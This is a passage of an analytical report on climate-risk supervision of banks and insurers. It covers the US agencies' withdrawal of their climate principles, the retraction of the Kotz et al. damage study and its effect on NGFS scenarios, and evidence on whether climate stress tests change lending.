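When an insurer has made long-term promises, a supervisor who asks about 2050 is asking about obligations the insurer has already taken on. Those obligations don't prove that the climate losses are large. A life insurer that holds mostly government bonds might lose little in any scenario milder than the actuaries' worst.

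### Risk supervision or climate policy

Cochrane inferred supervisors' motive for focusing on climate from the risks they leave out. His examples were a pandemic that kills 10% of those infected or of the whole population, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a US government default and a cyberattack that wipes out the accounts at Citibank. He argued that any of these could cause a panic within a few years. He also quoted the NGFS's statement that it aims to "mobilize mainstream finance" for the transition to a sustainable economy, and said financial regulators are not allowed to mobilise finance for projects they like.

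The list is a better argument about priorities than about motive. American supervisors have specific expectations for some other risks, including interest rates and cyber threats, as Resources notes. Resources argues that climate also needs its own approach because physical risks are trending upward, the timing of losses is deeply uncertain, and banks need new models and data. The last two reasons hardly set climate apart from a war over Taiwan, whose timing is also uncertain and which banks also lack models for. The upward trend does set it apart, because it means that a bank's record of storm losses will come to understate its risk.

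The NGFS's stated aim is harder to explain away, because it includes helping to finance the transition as well as managing risk. The network's members supervise banks, so outsiders can fairly wonder which purpose lies behind a particular rule. Some supporters of climate supervision openly want both. Marilyn Waite of the Hewlett Foundation told the Senate Banking Committee that the challenge goes far beyond protecting the financial system. She wanted the Federal Reserve to use banks' emissions data to raise the risk rating of loans that drive climate change.

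Emissions are a poor measure of a lender's risk. The profitable oil company in Kalinowski's example may be a safe borrower, while a 25-year mortgage on a solar-powered house beside a rising river is not a safe loan. A capital rule based on where floods recur clearly concerns the bank's losses. Supervisors have more to explain if they base the rule on the borrower's emissions, as with the buffer for high-emitting sectors, one of the options in the NGFS's 2026 guide.

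Gelzinis based his argument on the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 crisis. He told the committee that the act directs regulators to consider the risks a bank creates for other firms as well as the risks it faces. On this reading, banks that finance heavy emissions should bear the costs they impose on other banks. The argument has a basis in law, but Senator Patrick Toomey, the committee's senior Republican, said that cutting off capital to heavy emitters would have no meaningful effect on the climate. If he is right, making banks bear these costs would barely reduce the danger that justifies it. A single country's banks finance only part of the world's emissions, and a borrower they turn away may find another lender.

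The two sides disagree less about the law than they seem to. Waller said that his role was not to be a climate policymaker. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, used almost the same words while supporting the 2023 principles as ordinary risk management, according to Green Central Banking's *US banking regulators withdraw climate risk principles* (2025). Toomey's statement to the Senate committee that climate policy was clearly beyond the Federal Reserve's authority and Gelzinis's statement that climate-related financial risk was clearly within it can both be true.

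Gelzinis went further and said failing to reduce these risks would violate the duties Congress had given regulators. That seems too strong. Congress wrote the safety and soundness standards in general terms, which lets agencies act on a material climate risk but also leaves them considerable discretion over which risks to single out. Toomey's argument about expertise was better. He asked why anyone should think the Federal Reserve understands climate risk better than the banks it regulates. It probably doesn't, but a supervisor doesn't need to be able to predict a flood to check whether a bank knows which of its borrowers are insured.

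Bowman feared that agencies could use bank examinations, which are largely confidential, to pursue climate policy out of public view. An examiner who keeps asking about a bank's oil loans may persuade it to stop making them, without any public rule that a court or Congress could review. She also feared that compliance costs would make credit more expensive, including in poorer communities. Her concern about secrecy applies even where climate risk is real, and publishing supervisory expectations would address it better than publishing none.

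Another way to prepare for shocks that nobody can predict is to make banks hold more capital against all of them. Cochrane told the senators that he favoured this, and Waller described a milder version, in which the Federal Reserve watches for general weaknesses such as too much debt and remains fairly agnostic about what might set off a crisis. General capital protects a bank from both floods and wars, and the supervisor doesn't have to defend a damage function. But it doesn't help a bank decide which river valley to lend in. It also doesn't affect a life insurer's choice of investments unless the insurance supervisor raises capital requirements too.

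### What European law changes

EU legislators have answered much of the mandate objection. Article 45a of Solvency II explicitly covers climate scenarios for insurers. For banks, according to the Spanish bank BBVA, the revised Capital Requirements Directive creates a legal duty to address environmental and climate risks that arise from the move to climate neutrality by 2050. A critic can still argue that these laws are unwise, but a supervisor who enforces them is doing what the legislature asked.

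The ECB describes its role as taking climate policy as given. Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, said in *Policymakers as policy takers* (2023) that central banks and supervisors do not make climate policy but have to allow for its effects to do their jobs. He repeated the point in a speech in February 2025. The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, similarly placed the primary responsibility on governments in *Climate, nature and monetary policy* (May 2026).

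On this account, a carbon tax is like a change in interest rates for a bank supervisor, who did not choose it but has to know which borrowers it will hurt. The ECB's approach to fossil fuels is broadly consistent with this view. Banks remain free to finance fossil fuels if they can show that they manage the risk, according to GRC Report's *ECB’s Elderson Signals Climate Risk Is No Longer Optional for Banks*.

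The line is less clear in monetary policy. The ECB has said that it will adapt its monetary measures, if necessary, so that they also support the path to the Paris Agreement's goals. That goes beyond taking climate policy as given. The EU's treaties permit it because they require the ECB to support the EU's general economic policies as long as this does not compromise price stability. The Federal Reserve has no such mandate, so the ECB's approach may be unlawful for the Federal Reserve, but that would not make it improper for the ECB.

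### The American withdrawal

The Federal Reserve joined the NGFS in December 2020, according to AFP's *US Fed withdraws from global climate change initiative* (2025). It left on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration. The Federal Reserve (2025) said it left because the network's work had broadened into issues outside the Board's statutory mandate. Yung's *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium* reports that five governors voted to leave, two abstained and none voted against. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, left four days after the Fed, according to Banking Dive.

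The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then abandoned the 2023 principles on 31 March 2025 as "overly burdensome and duplicative", according to Reg Report's *OCC reverses course on climate-related principles; large banks no longer must follow* (2025). On 16 October all three agencies announced that they were withdrawing the principles. Five of the Federal Reserve's seven governors approved the withdrawal.

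In their *Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management for Large Financial Institutions*, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC reasoned that the principles might distract from other risks and were unnecessary because banks must already manage all material risks. They did not claim that climate risk was immaterial or outside their mandate, and a footnote adds that the withdrawal neither requires nor prohibits considering any particular risk. An American bank that ignores the flood risk to its mortgages can still be in breach of the general standards, although it no longer has the agencies' guidance to use scenarios to look for that risk.

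The evidence behind the decision was thin. In *Rescission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management*, a short memo from Federal Reserve staff, Van Der Weide, Sahni and colleagues (2025) assert that the principles "may be distracting" large banks but give no figures for cost or staff time. Waller (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, wrote only "Good riddance" in his *Statement on Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management*.

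Governor Barr voted against the withdrawal and made the fullest case against it in *Statement on the rescission of the principles for climate-related financial risk management* (2025). He argued that climate-related risks had grown since 2023, citing Hurricane Helene, the California wildfires and the floods in central Texas. He wrote that such disasters bear directly on the Federal Reserve's safety and soundness mandate because they cause defaults and reduce the value of what banks own. He found "literally no evidence" in the agencies' notice to justify the reversal.

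Barr was right about the notice, but he named no bank in his statement that those disasters had seriously weakened. Neither he nor the staff memo used the results of the Federal Reserve's pilot, the agency's most direct evidence on the question.

Politics explains the timing of the withdrawal better than any new finding does. The withdrawal followed pressure from Trump and Republican lawmakers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed, FDIC Withdraw Climate-Related Financial Risk Standards* (2025). Waller and Bowman had set out their criticisms in 2023, under a Democratic president, so the pressure doesn't make those arguments wrong. But the vote brought no new evidence, so it is no reason to revise estimates of climate losses. Europe's continued work doesn't show that the losses are large either, because EU law now requires it.

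The withdrawal does show how easily agencies can drop guidance that rests on general powers, since a change of majority was enough. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC have since continued to narrow supervision in other areas. In June 2026 they removed further references to reputation risk from their joint documents (Federal Reserve, *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk*, 2026). Critics had long complained that examiners used reputation to press banks into dropping lawful but unpopular customers, which is close to what Bowman feared from climate guidance.

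Some of the work continues in the US as monitoring of weather risk. In *Statement on the Recission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management*, Cook (2025) wrote that she still expected large banks to monitor their "weather-related risks", and the OCC said that its existing guidance covers severe weather. Resources expects American firms to concentrate on physical risk and play down transition risk, which is more politically contentious. Weather risk fits within Waller's near-term test, but there is a danger that banks will judge it only from past losses.

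Two weeks before the American announcement, the ECB said that "taking a step back is not an option". It was still working on climate in November 2026, when *From recognition to integration* (Hutchinson, 2026) reviewed its progress and the role of its climate change centre.

### A duty written into statute

Eight Democratic senators have proposed requiring the exercise by law, so that a new majority at the Federal Reserve could not end it. The U.S. Senate's *Climate Change Financial Risk Act of 2025* (2025), as introduced, would make the Federal Reserve develop three scenarios: warming of 1.5°C, warming of 2°C, and the warming expected from policies already in force. Every two years the Fed would test whether firms with at least $250 billion in assets had enough capital to absorb the losses in each scenario. It could also test firms with more than $100 billion, and would survey smaller ones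 down to $10 billion.

The first three tests would have no adverse consequences for the firms. After that, if the Federal Reserve was not satisfied with a firm's plan for dealing with its weaknesses, the firm could not pay dividends or buy back shares. The scenarios would have to account for mass migration and international conflict, which the usual models leave out.

The sponsors maintain that the Federal Deposit Insurance Act and the Dodd-Frank Act already authorize the Federal Reserve to consider climate risk. Their bill would require it to. If Congress passed the bill, critics could no longer accuse the Federal Reserve of inventing the task, and elected politicians would answer for it, as Toomey said they should. Bowman's objection would remain, because the Federal Reserve would have to decide whether to block a bank's dividends partly on the basis of long-range loss estimates that would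 be as speculative as before.

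## What the retraction of a central damage study showed

Nobody can yet check an estimated loss for 2050 against what happened, so most disputes about such figures stay open. The damage function that the NGFS adopted in November 2024 could be partly tested, because the economists and climate scientists behind it had published their data and code. Other researchers reran the analysis to see how well the evidence supported the result, and found that much of the result depended on faulty figures from Uzbekistan. The authors retracted the study in December 2025.

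### How the study arrived at 19%

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany, published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature* in April 2024. They used about 40 years of economic records from more than 1,600 regions and compared each region with itself in other years, so that lasting differences between hot and cool places would not distort the result. Using average temperature alone, they projected an income loss of 13% by 2049. Adding temperature swings and three measures of rainfall raised the projected loss to 19%.

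The size of the loss also depends on how long a hot year goes on holding back growth. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

growth this year = b₀ × warming this year + b₁ × warming last year + … + b₁₀ × warming ten years ago + everything else,

where "warming" is the change in temperature from one year to the next. If only b₀ differs from zero, a permanent rise of 1°C lowers output once and growth then returns to normal. If the later terms are also negative, output keeps slipping for years, and the total loss is the sum of all the terms. Suppose each of the eleven terms takes 1% off output. The total is about 11%. If the effect instead halves every year, the total is about 2%. Kotz and colleagues found effects that lasted up to eight to ten years for temperature and about four for rainfall. They considered this approach conservative because it did not assume that the damage to growth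 lasts forever.

They then fed the results of 21 climate models into these equations. They estimated that average income by mid-century would be 19% lower than without climate change, whatever happened to emissions in the meantime, with a "likely" range of 11–29%. That loss amounted to $38 trillion a year (adjusted for price differences between countries), six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. For 2100, with high emissions, the loss was about 62%, roughly three times earlier estimates.

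The paper itself contained reasons for caution. The climate variables explained less than 5% of the past variation in growth, and the projections covered temperature changes far larger than any in the records. One of Nature's anonymous reviewers wrote of having "a hard time in believing the results", according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, but approved the paper after an exchange with the authors.

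The NGFS adopted the function about six months after publication, and its estimated loss for 2050 under Current Policies tripled to 15%. The estimate for 2100 was 30%, which Carbon Tracker still considered much too low because it left out tipping points (*New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*).

### One country's data

Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang tested the result by rerunning the analysis with one country left out each time. Leaving out most countries made little difference, but without Uzbekistan the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% by 2050 and from 62% to 23% by 2100.

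In the study's data, Uzbekistan's output fell by almost 90% in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90% in 2010. But World Bank figures put the country's annual growth over the past four decades between -0.2% and 7.7%.

PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the false collapse to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995–1999 came from United Nations reports and were converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that allow for differences in prices. The figures from 2000 onward came from Uzbekistan's own statistics agency. The economy therefore appeared to shrink to a fraction of its size between 1999 and 2000, when the source changed.

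One country among so many could matter this much because a regression of this kind minimizes the sum of squared errors, so missing one annual growth figure by 90 percentage points counts as much as missing 900 of them by 3 points each. The model also compared each year's growth with temperature changes in that year and the ten before it, which probably made the problem worse by giving a false collapse eleven chances to coincide with unusual weather.

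### Why neighbouring regions add little information

The other critique came from a researcher who also worked at PIK. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, argued that the study had much less evidence than its 1,600 regions suggested.

A country's 20 regions might all slump after a hot summer. If their economies were independent, the slumps would be 20 pieces of evidence that heat harms growth. But if a banking crisis hit the whole country that year, all 20 regions would have slumped anyway, and the hot summer could be a coincidence. The slumps would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to 20.

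Schötz measured how close the real data came to this. He took the part of each region's growth that the model could not explain and compared it between regions, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they move in perfect step. Regions of the same country scored 0.65 on average. A standard formula converts such a correlation, r, into the number of independent observations that n regions are worth:

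effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

The study had about 20 regions per country. With r at 0.65, they provide about as much information on the country's average growth as 1.5 independent regions would. Less information is lost about the effect of weather, because weather differs somewhat from region to region, but margins of error that ignore the correlation will still be much too narrow.

Kotz and colleagues had allowed for correlation between different years in the same region, where Schötz found almost none, but not between different regions in the same year. When he corrected for this, average temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect on growth in any of the eleven years. His tests for choosing between models favoured leaving out most of the climate variables, and in some versions all of them. Kotz and colleagues could distinguish between the damage under high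 and low emissions from 2049 onward, but Schötz could not at any point before 2100. This last result matters to supervisors because they use the scenarios largely to compare a hot future with a cooler one.

A result that is not statistically significant means that these records are consistent with zero damage and also with a very large loss.

The two critiques also support different charges. The Uzbek data made the central estimate wrong, or at least badly supported, which can happen in any field. Treating 20 connected regions as independent made the estimate look more certain than it was, which is false precision in the strict sense. The study did give a range, as critics of climate scenarios ask, but its lower end was 11%, and removing Uzbekistan alone lowered the estimate to 6%.

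### The revision and the retraction

The authors posted a revised analysis in August 2025, on the day Nature published the critique by Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang. They corrected the Uzbek figures, left out growth rates calculated across a change of data source, controlled for long-run economic trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The table combines results from PIK's answers and from PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025).

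| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Income loss by mid-century | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Yearly damage | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |

The Independent (2025) and Euronews (2025) also reported a fall from 99% to 91% in the chance that, by mid-century, repairing climate damage would cost more than building resilience. Their description is probably imprecise, because the study compared damage with the cost of cutting emissions.

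The central estimate had changed little, and Leonie Wenz, one of the authors, said the main conclusions held. Hsiang was unconvinced because the authors had changed their method as well as the data. He told the Washington Post that altering an experiment to reach a preferred answer was "antithetical to the scientific method". PIK replied that every change addressed a point in the critiques.

The new controls may well be improvements, and nothing in the record proves that the authors picked them for their result. But the original method gives 6% without Uzbekistan, and the revised method gives 17% with corrected Uzbek data. Neither figure relies on the faulty numbers, so the gap is worrying for a supervisor. PIK offers the reassurance that the revised estimate stays within its uncertainty range when Uzbekistan is removed, but that range starts at 6%, so the estimate could fall by more than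 half and remain within it.

For the invented bank described earlier, each percentage point of lost output added €8 million to expected losses. The added loss would be €152 million at the study's original 19%, €136 million at its revised 17% and €48 million at 6%. The revised likely range gives an added loss of €48 million to €248 million, before the bank allows for any doubt about how its borrowers would respond.

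Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his objection either, because regions far apart can still belong to the same economy. In a statement sent by PIK (2025), the authors replied that they had chosen the 500 km limit because they found that the correlations weakened with distance. They said they had also shown how the uncertainty changed with a limit of 1,000 km, or with regions grouped by country.

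Both sides can be right about how correlations change with distance, but Schötz has the stronger argument. Across the whole world, correlations do weaken with distance, since distant regions are mostly in different countries. Within a country, however, Schötz found an average correlation of 0.66 for regions more than 1,000 km apart, practically the same as for closer ones. In China, Brazil and the United States, the average for all pairs of regions was above 0.75. These figures come from the original model, and the revised one may differ somewhat, but a 500 km limit would miss much of the correlation between distant regions of the same country, such as Texas and New York.

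Nature decided the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they and the institute took full responsibility for the original oversight. They planned to submit a new version for peer review but gave no date.

Schötz sent his critique to Nature on 8 May 2024, three weeks after the study came out, and the journal took 15 months to publish it, according to *Too Big to Fail* by Roger Pielke Jr. Pielke is an American political scientist and a frequent critic of how climate research reaches policy. By his account, Nature put a public warning about the paper's reliability on its website on 6 November 2024, the same week the NGFS released the scenarios built on it.

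### What the NGFS told its users

The NGFS kept the scenarios online and added notices. In the one on its Phase V page, it said that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". That was true of the central estimate, but the bottom of the likely range had nearly halved, and nobody had yet reviewed the revision. The longer notice that opens the *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*, by Ju, Anz and colleagues (2025), omits the phrase. It lists the affected results and warns that climate damage could also turn out worse than the scenarios show.

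| Affected by the retraction | Not affected |
|---|---|
| NiGEM's results for physical risk, and for physical and transition risk combined | Results for transition risk alone, including emissions and carbon prices |
| The runs of REMIND-MAgPIE that include physical damage | The other runs of the three integrated assessment models |
| Estimates of lost GDP taken from the damage function, including those for single countries | Separate estimates for heatwaves, droughts, cyclones and floods, which date from Phase IV |
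| | The short-term scenarios and all earlier phases |

A bank that had used Phase V only to see how a carbon tax would affect cement makers could therefore keep its results. But it would have to discard any comparison of the total costs of Current Policies and Net Zero 2050, because physical losses make up much of the difference.

On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) told users to keep it in mind when applying the Phase V results. It repeated that the scenarios are not forecasts and that neither the network nor its members accept liability for any use of them. Banks remain responsible for their own risk management.

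The disclaimer is normal for free, public data, but it is more awkward here because the network's members include the supervisors who ask firms for the analysis, and firms have good reason to start from scenarios their supervisor helped produce. Those supervisors could have checked the function themselves. Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, estimated that anyone with the code could have confirmed the Uzbek problem in about a day. The institute's members would gain from lighter climate supervision, but the estimate is plausible because the test only requires deleting one country and rerunning the programs.

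Hopper had also published a critique of the function in December 2024. He did not find the Uzbek error then, but he objected that, in the function, a temperature change affected growth as much seven years later as in the year it happened. He found the statistical case for this weak, and argued that the same procedure could easily have produced much smaller losses. He called for a review of how the NGFS controls its models.

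The NGFS has since set up an independent scientific advisory committee for future scenarios. Independence matters because PIK, where the study's three authors worked, also helps build the NGFS scenarios, and an outside committee is more likely to ask for a test that the network's own modellers have not thought of. PIK's dual role is not evidence of anything improper, and the institute also employed one of the study's sharpest critics.

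The NGFS promised new long-term scenarios with an updated method by the end of 2026, and they had not yet appeared among the 2026 publications on its website in late October. According to the project description in PIK's *NGFS VI*, the work runs until 31 December 2026, with further changes in 2027. The description does not name a damage function. Until the new scenarios arrive, a firm that wants an NGFS estimate of the damage from gradual warming can choose between a function based on the retracted study and an older one that the NGFS replaced because it considered only average temperature. Some EU insurers may have to make that choice, because their new legal duty takes effect on 30 January 2027.

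### Whether to drop the figures

Pielke's *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* argues that the NGFS should have gone much further, and that the only proper way to apply the Phase V results is to ignore them. He seems to be right about the losses from gradual warming. The damage study's own authors no longer stand behind the published version, and the NGFS could have withdrawn those loss figures, or restored the Phase IV ones, without changing anything else. But his advice would also discard the emissions paths and carbon prices, which do not depend on the study.

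The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* argues that climate change remains dangerous even if the exact damage is disputed. The institute has made its own projections from other data, without the Uzbek error, and reports that they agree with those of Kotz and colleagues "in sign and order of magnitude". This is useful support for the view that warming causes substantial losses, although the institute has its own estimates to defend. It does little to support the precise figure of 19%, because 6% and 31% could both count as the same order of magnitude. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* similarly points to a broad consensus, which never rested on one paper, that climate damage will be large.

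The institute's point about openness is stronger. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang could find the error because the data were public. The vendors that supplied disaster models to the six American banks in the Federal Reserve's pilot kept their data private, so a mistake of the same size in one of those models could go unnoticed for years.

The NGFS describes its scenarios as illustrations of plausible pathways. That defends the policy paths but not the damage function, which is an empirical claim about how warming affects output. The NGFS had introduced the new function, which tripled the estimated losses, as an improvement that reflected the latest science. The retraction of the study behind it is therefore a reason to withdraw those estimates.

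The retraction also counts against the claim by actuaries and others that nearly all the errors in climate models make losses look too small. This error made losses look about three times as large, on Hsiang's figures. It took a long time to become public, perhaps partly because a high number did not surprise people who expected one. Lint Barrage, an economist at ETH Zurich whom Pielke quotes from the New York Times, said that researchers can sense "an expectation of finding large estimates". The retraction leaves the actuaries' main argument intact, because Kotz and colleagues also left out sea-level rise and tipping points, and correcting the Uzbek data does not add them. But that argument now has to rest on those omissions, without the support of a large estimate from past weather.

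### Whether anyone had to change a decision

Pielke lists the World Bank, the OECD, the US Congressional Budget Office and the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility among the institutions outside banking that had also picked up the study. He adds that, through the NGFS, it has "a potential financial impact on just about everyone". Hopper wrote that the new function could justify stricter targets, fines in Europe and possibly more capital. But in Pielke's two articles, neither man names a bank that had to hold more capital because of the 19%, or one that could hold less after the retraction.

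Timing partly explains this. *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, lists supervisors that have used NGFS scenarios in stress tests. The Bank of England, the ECB and the Bank of Canada used Phase II, Singapore's supervisor used Phase III, and the authorities in Hong Kong and Japan used Phase IV. All these exercises therefore relied on earlier damage estimates. Phase V had been out for only nine months when Nature published the critiques.

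Decisions inside firms are harder to trace because banks and insurers report their internal capital assessments to supervisors in confidence. An insurer could have used the Phase V losses in its ORSA, set aside money because of them and later released it without anyone outside knowing. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's new expectations, under which a climate scenario can lead to a higher capital requirement, took effect on the day of the retraction.

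If nobody had to change anything, supervisors can take some comfort, because the error did not harm lending or premiums and treating the figures as exploratory worked as a safeguard. But the same fact supports those who call the exercise a ritual. The estimated loss tripled in 2024 and lost its scientific basis a year later. If neither change affected a loan, the estimate was probably not informing many loans to begin with.

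If some firms did have to reverse a decision, the false-precision charge becomes much more serious, because a mistake in Uzbekistan's exchange rates will have cost customers or shareholders money. Supervisors would then have to test a damage function before firms use it, much as they require banks and insurers to test their own capital models. Supervisors could find out whether any firm reversed a decision by asking each one what it recalculated after 3 December 2025, and whether the new result changed a limit, a price or an amount of capital. In its statement that day, the NGFS asked users to be aware of the retraction, but did not ask them to recalculate anything or report back.

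## Whether the exercise changes decisions or becomes a compliance ritual

A bank can run a climate scenario and show the results to its board and supervisor without changing a single loan. Critics who call the exercise a ritual think this is the usual outcome. Their objection applies even when the loss estimates are accurate, because an estimate is useless if nobody acts on it. By the same reasoning, a rough estimate can be useful if it leads a bank to notice that a third of its mortgages are on one flood plain.

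### How a firm can pass the check and keep the risk

The general argument comes from Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he tried to explain why auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Outsiders usually can't judge directly whether a hospital treats its patients well, so the hospital sets up policies, committees and records for them to inspect. Inspecting these takes less work than judging the treatment and is easier to defend, but it shows only that the system exists and that people filled in the forms.

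Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. In what he called decoupling, an organisation hands the paperwork to a separate unit while everyone else carries on as before. In what he called colonisation, the checks reach the core work and distort it, because staff begin to favour whatever they can document.

In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), Power applied the idea to the financial crisis. Banks had gone into the crisis with elaborate firm-wide systems for managing risk. He argued that these systems had developed around the need to leave a trail for auditors, and were badly suited to risks that spread between firms. This can happen even when the risk officer does every step carefully and the inspector checks it honestly.

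Climate scenario analysis is unusually prone to becoming a compliance ritual because the outcome is so far away. A supervisor can check whether a bank ran two scenarios, whether a committee approved the assumptions, and whether the result appears in the board's minutes, but it can't observe whether the bank is well prepared for 2050.

Power explains how a ritual can arise, but he doesn't prove that any particular exercise is one. Pilots' checklists are procedures too, and they prevent crashes. His argument predicts that firms will change their documents but not their decisions, and this can be tested.

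### Signs of a ritual

The clearest sign that the exercise has become a compliance ritual is that its results are never used to set prices, lending limits or capital. A supervisor can test for this by asking what the firm would have done differently if the estimated loss had been ten times larger. If the answer is "nothing", the estimate played no part in the firm's decision.

Boards that merely "note" the report are weaker evidence of a compliance ritual, because directors may be confused rather than indifferent. Firms in the Bank of England's exercise found the results hard to explain to their boards, according to Ranger and colleagues. This was partly because transition costs are temporary while physical damage lasts, so the two loss figures are not directly comparable.

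Supervisors could easily measure copied text, because they receive an ORSA from every insurer in their market and could compare each climate chapter with last year's and with those of competitors. Some repetition is reasonable, since an insurer whose business hasn't changed may have nothing new to report.

The use of shared scenarios and vendors is the weakest evidence that the exercise has become a compliance ritual. *Navigating Climate Headwinds* (McDaniels, Rismanchi and Gringel, 2021), a report from the Institute of International Finance, a bank lobby group, found that 40% of 20 large banks surveyed already used NGFS scenarios in their voluntary analysis. Common scenarios make results comparable, and a small insurer would waste money building its own. Copying becomes suspicious when the scenario doesn't fit the firm, for example if an insurer of Alpine hotels reports on sea-level rise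 because the vendor's template includes it.

### What supervisors found

EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, examined how insurers used climate scenarios in 2024. Its *Public statement on the monitoring exercise* reports that most of the insurers examined now include climate scenarios in their Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), unlike in 2021. Many quantify the risk, and a growing number link the assessment to specific management actions.

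The increase in scenarios shows only that insurers carried out the procedure, and Power warned against taking that kind of progress at face value. The management actions are better evidence, but EIOPA neither counts them nor gives an example. It also found that insurers in some parts of the market still made limited use of the results in strategy and capital planning. They had trouble looking beyond the ORSA's usual time horizon, partly because their business plans did not extend that far.

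The sample covered about 85% of the market but only about 26% of the firms, so it left out most small insurers. These insurers can least afford the work and are probably the most likely to buy a standard report.

EIOPA also found that countries whose insurers had comparable exposures reached different conclusions about whether climate risk was material. Differences in the insurers' actual risks did not seem to fully justify these different conclusions, which suggests that they depend partly on the method or on how thoroughly the insurer assessed the risk.

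The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) was harsher about British firms. The European Actuary quotes it as finding "little evidence" that many firms properly considered climate risks in their decisions. The PRA's *CP10/25* (2025), the consultation paper for its new rules, called progress since 2019 uneven. By then firms had had six years to meet the PRA's climate expectations, so inexperience was no longer much of an excuse.

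*Stress Testing European Banks' Transition Risk and Lending Behavior* (de Bandt, Nefzi and Werner, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank reviewed banks' practices in 2022 and found substantial deficiencies. The ECB gave each bank deadlines, with full compliance due by the end of 2024, and has since imposed periodic penalty payments on a bank that fell short. The penalty shows that the ECB is serious, but not that the bank's loans became safer, because the ECB was enforcing its expectations about how banks manage climate risk.

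Banks give a more positive account. In a survey by AFME, a European bank lobby, and Oliver Wyman, a consulting firm (2023), 87% of the banks planned to run internal climate stress tests every year, though this doesn't show whether the tests change their decisions. AFME also said its members had built the ECB exercise into their risk management.

### What the work costs

The industry's complaint about cost is partly about duplication. McDaniels and colleagues counted at least 26 exercises for banks that authorities in 18 countries and the EU had run or announced by July 2021. The exercises differed in their scenarios, horizons and scope, and an international bank could face several. The lobby group feared this work would "crowd out" banks' own analysis and asked supervisors not to repeat an exercise at local subsidiaries when the home authority had already covered the whole banking group.

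Borrowers do some of the work too. Ranger and colleagues found that firms in the Bank of England's exercise had spent a lot of time asking companies for data, and that they often asked the same companies for the same data in slightly different formats.

These complaints seem fair, but they mostly describe the burden without measuring it. The American agencies that withdrew their climate principles, calling them a distraction, gave no figures either. The burden depends heavily on the size of the firm. In a hypothetical case, an exercise costs €300,000 in staff time and vendors' fees. For an insurer with €20 million of premiums, that is a serious expense, equal to 1.5% of its premiums. A large bank that loses 40% of any defaulted loan would recover the full cost if the exercise helped it avoid €750,000 of defaults, perhaps a single loan to a small company.

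McDaniels and colleagues, presenting the banks' position, wanted exercises that improved decisions, but they also argued that supervisors should not use long-term results to judge a bank's capital. That was reasonable, given how rough those results are, but results that don't affect capital are easier to ignore. If the industry wins this argument, it can't fairly cite the lack of consequences as proof that the exercise was pointless.

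### Comparing banks inside and outside a stress test

Several groups of researchers have looked at lending itself. Most of them compare how lending changed at banks that took a climate stress test with how it changed at banks that did not:

effect = change at tested banks − change at untested banks.

If tested banks cut their lending to steelmakers by 5% while untested banks raised theirs by 2%, the estimated effect of the test is a fall of 7 percentage points. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hit all banks alike, such as a slump in steel, but not of other events that affected only the tested banks at about the same time.

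The banks that took the ECB's 2022 climate stress test are the larger euro-area banks, which the ECB supervises directly. In November 2020, it had already published a guide for them on managing climate risk. It made some of them assess themselves against the guide in early 2021 and sent them individual feedback that September.

The French supervisor ran its pilot exercise from July 2020 to April 2021 with nine banking groups that held 85% of the country's banking assets. *Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy* (Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examines 1,673 syndicated loans made to French companies between 2015 and 2023. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend together, usually to a large company. The comparison group was smaller French banks and foreign banks that lent in France.

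Relative to those lenders, the tested groups increased their loans to high-emission companies by 38% and charged them about 0.16 percentage points more interest. They were also more likely to give these companies loans for green purposes or with terms tied to environmental performance. A bank that charges more for a risk has at least changed a decision, even if a supervisor might have expected it to lend less to heavy emitters.

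It is less clear whether the pilot caused the change. Participation was officially voluntary, so the banks that joined may have already been planning to change, though officials told Fuchs and colleagues that the nine groups had little choice. They also tested statistically for self-selection and found none. The test assumes that signing the United Nations' principles for responsible banking made a bank more likely to take part but did not otherwise affect its lending. That assumption is hard to accept, because they found a significant change in lending only among banks that had signed.

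The timing is also a problem. Fuchs and colleagues count everything from July 2020 as "after" the exercise, although the exercise had only just begun, and the ECB published its guide four months later. The result held when they excluded 2022 and 2023, when the ECB ran its own test, but this does not rule out an effect from the guide.

The borrowers' response looks somewhat like ritual compliance. High emitters that borrowed from a tested bank became 49 percentage points more likely to set a target for cutting emissions, but their emissions did not fall. Cutting emissions takes longer than setting a target, so a few more years of data could still show a fall.

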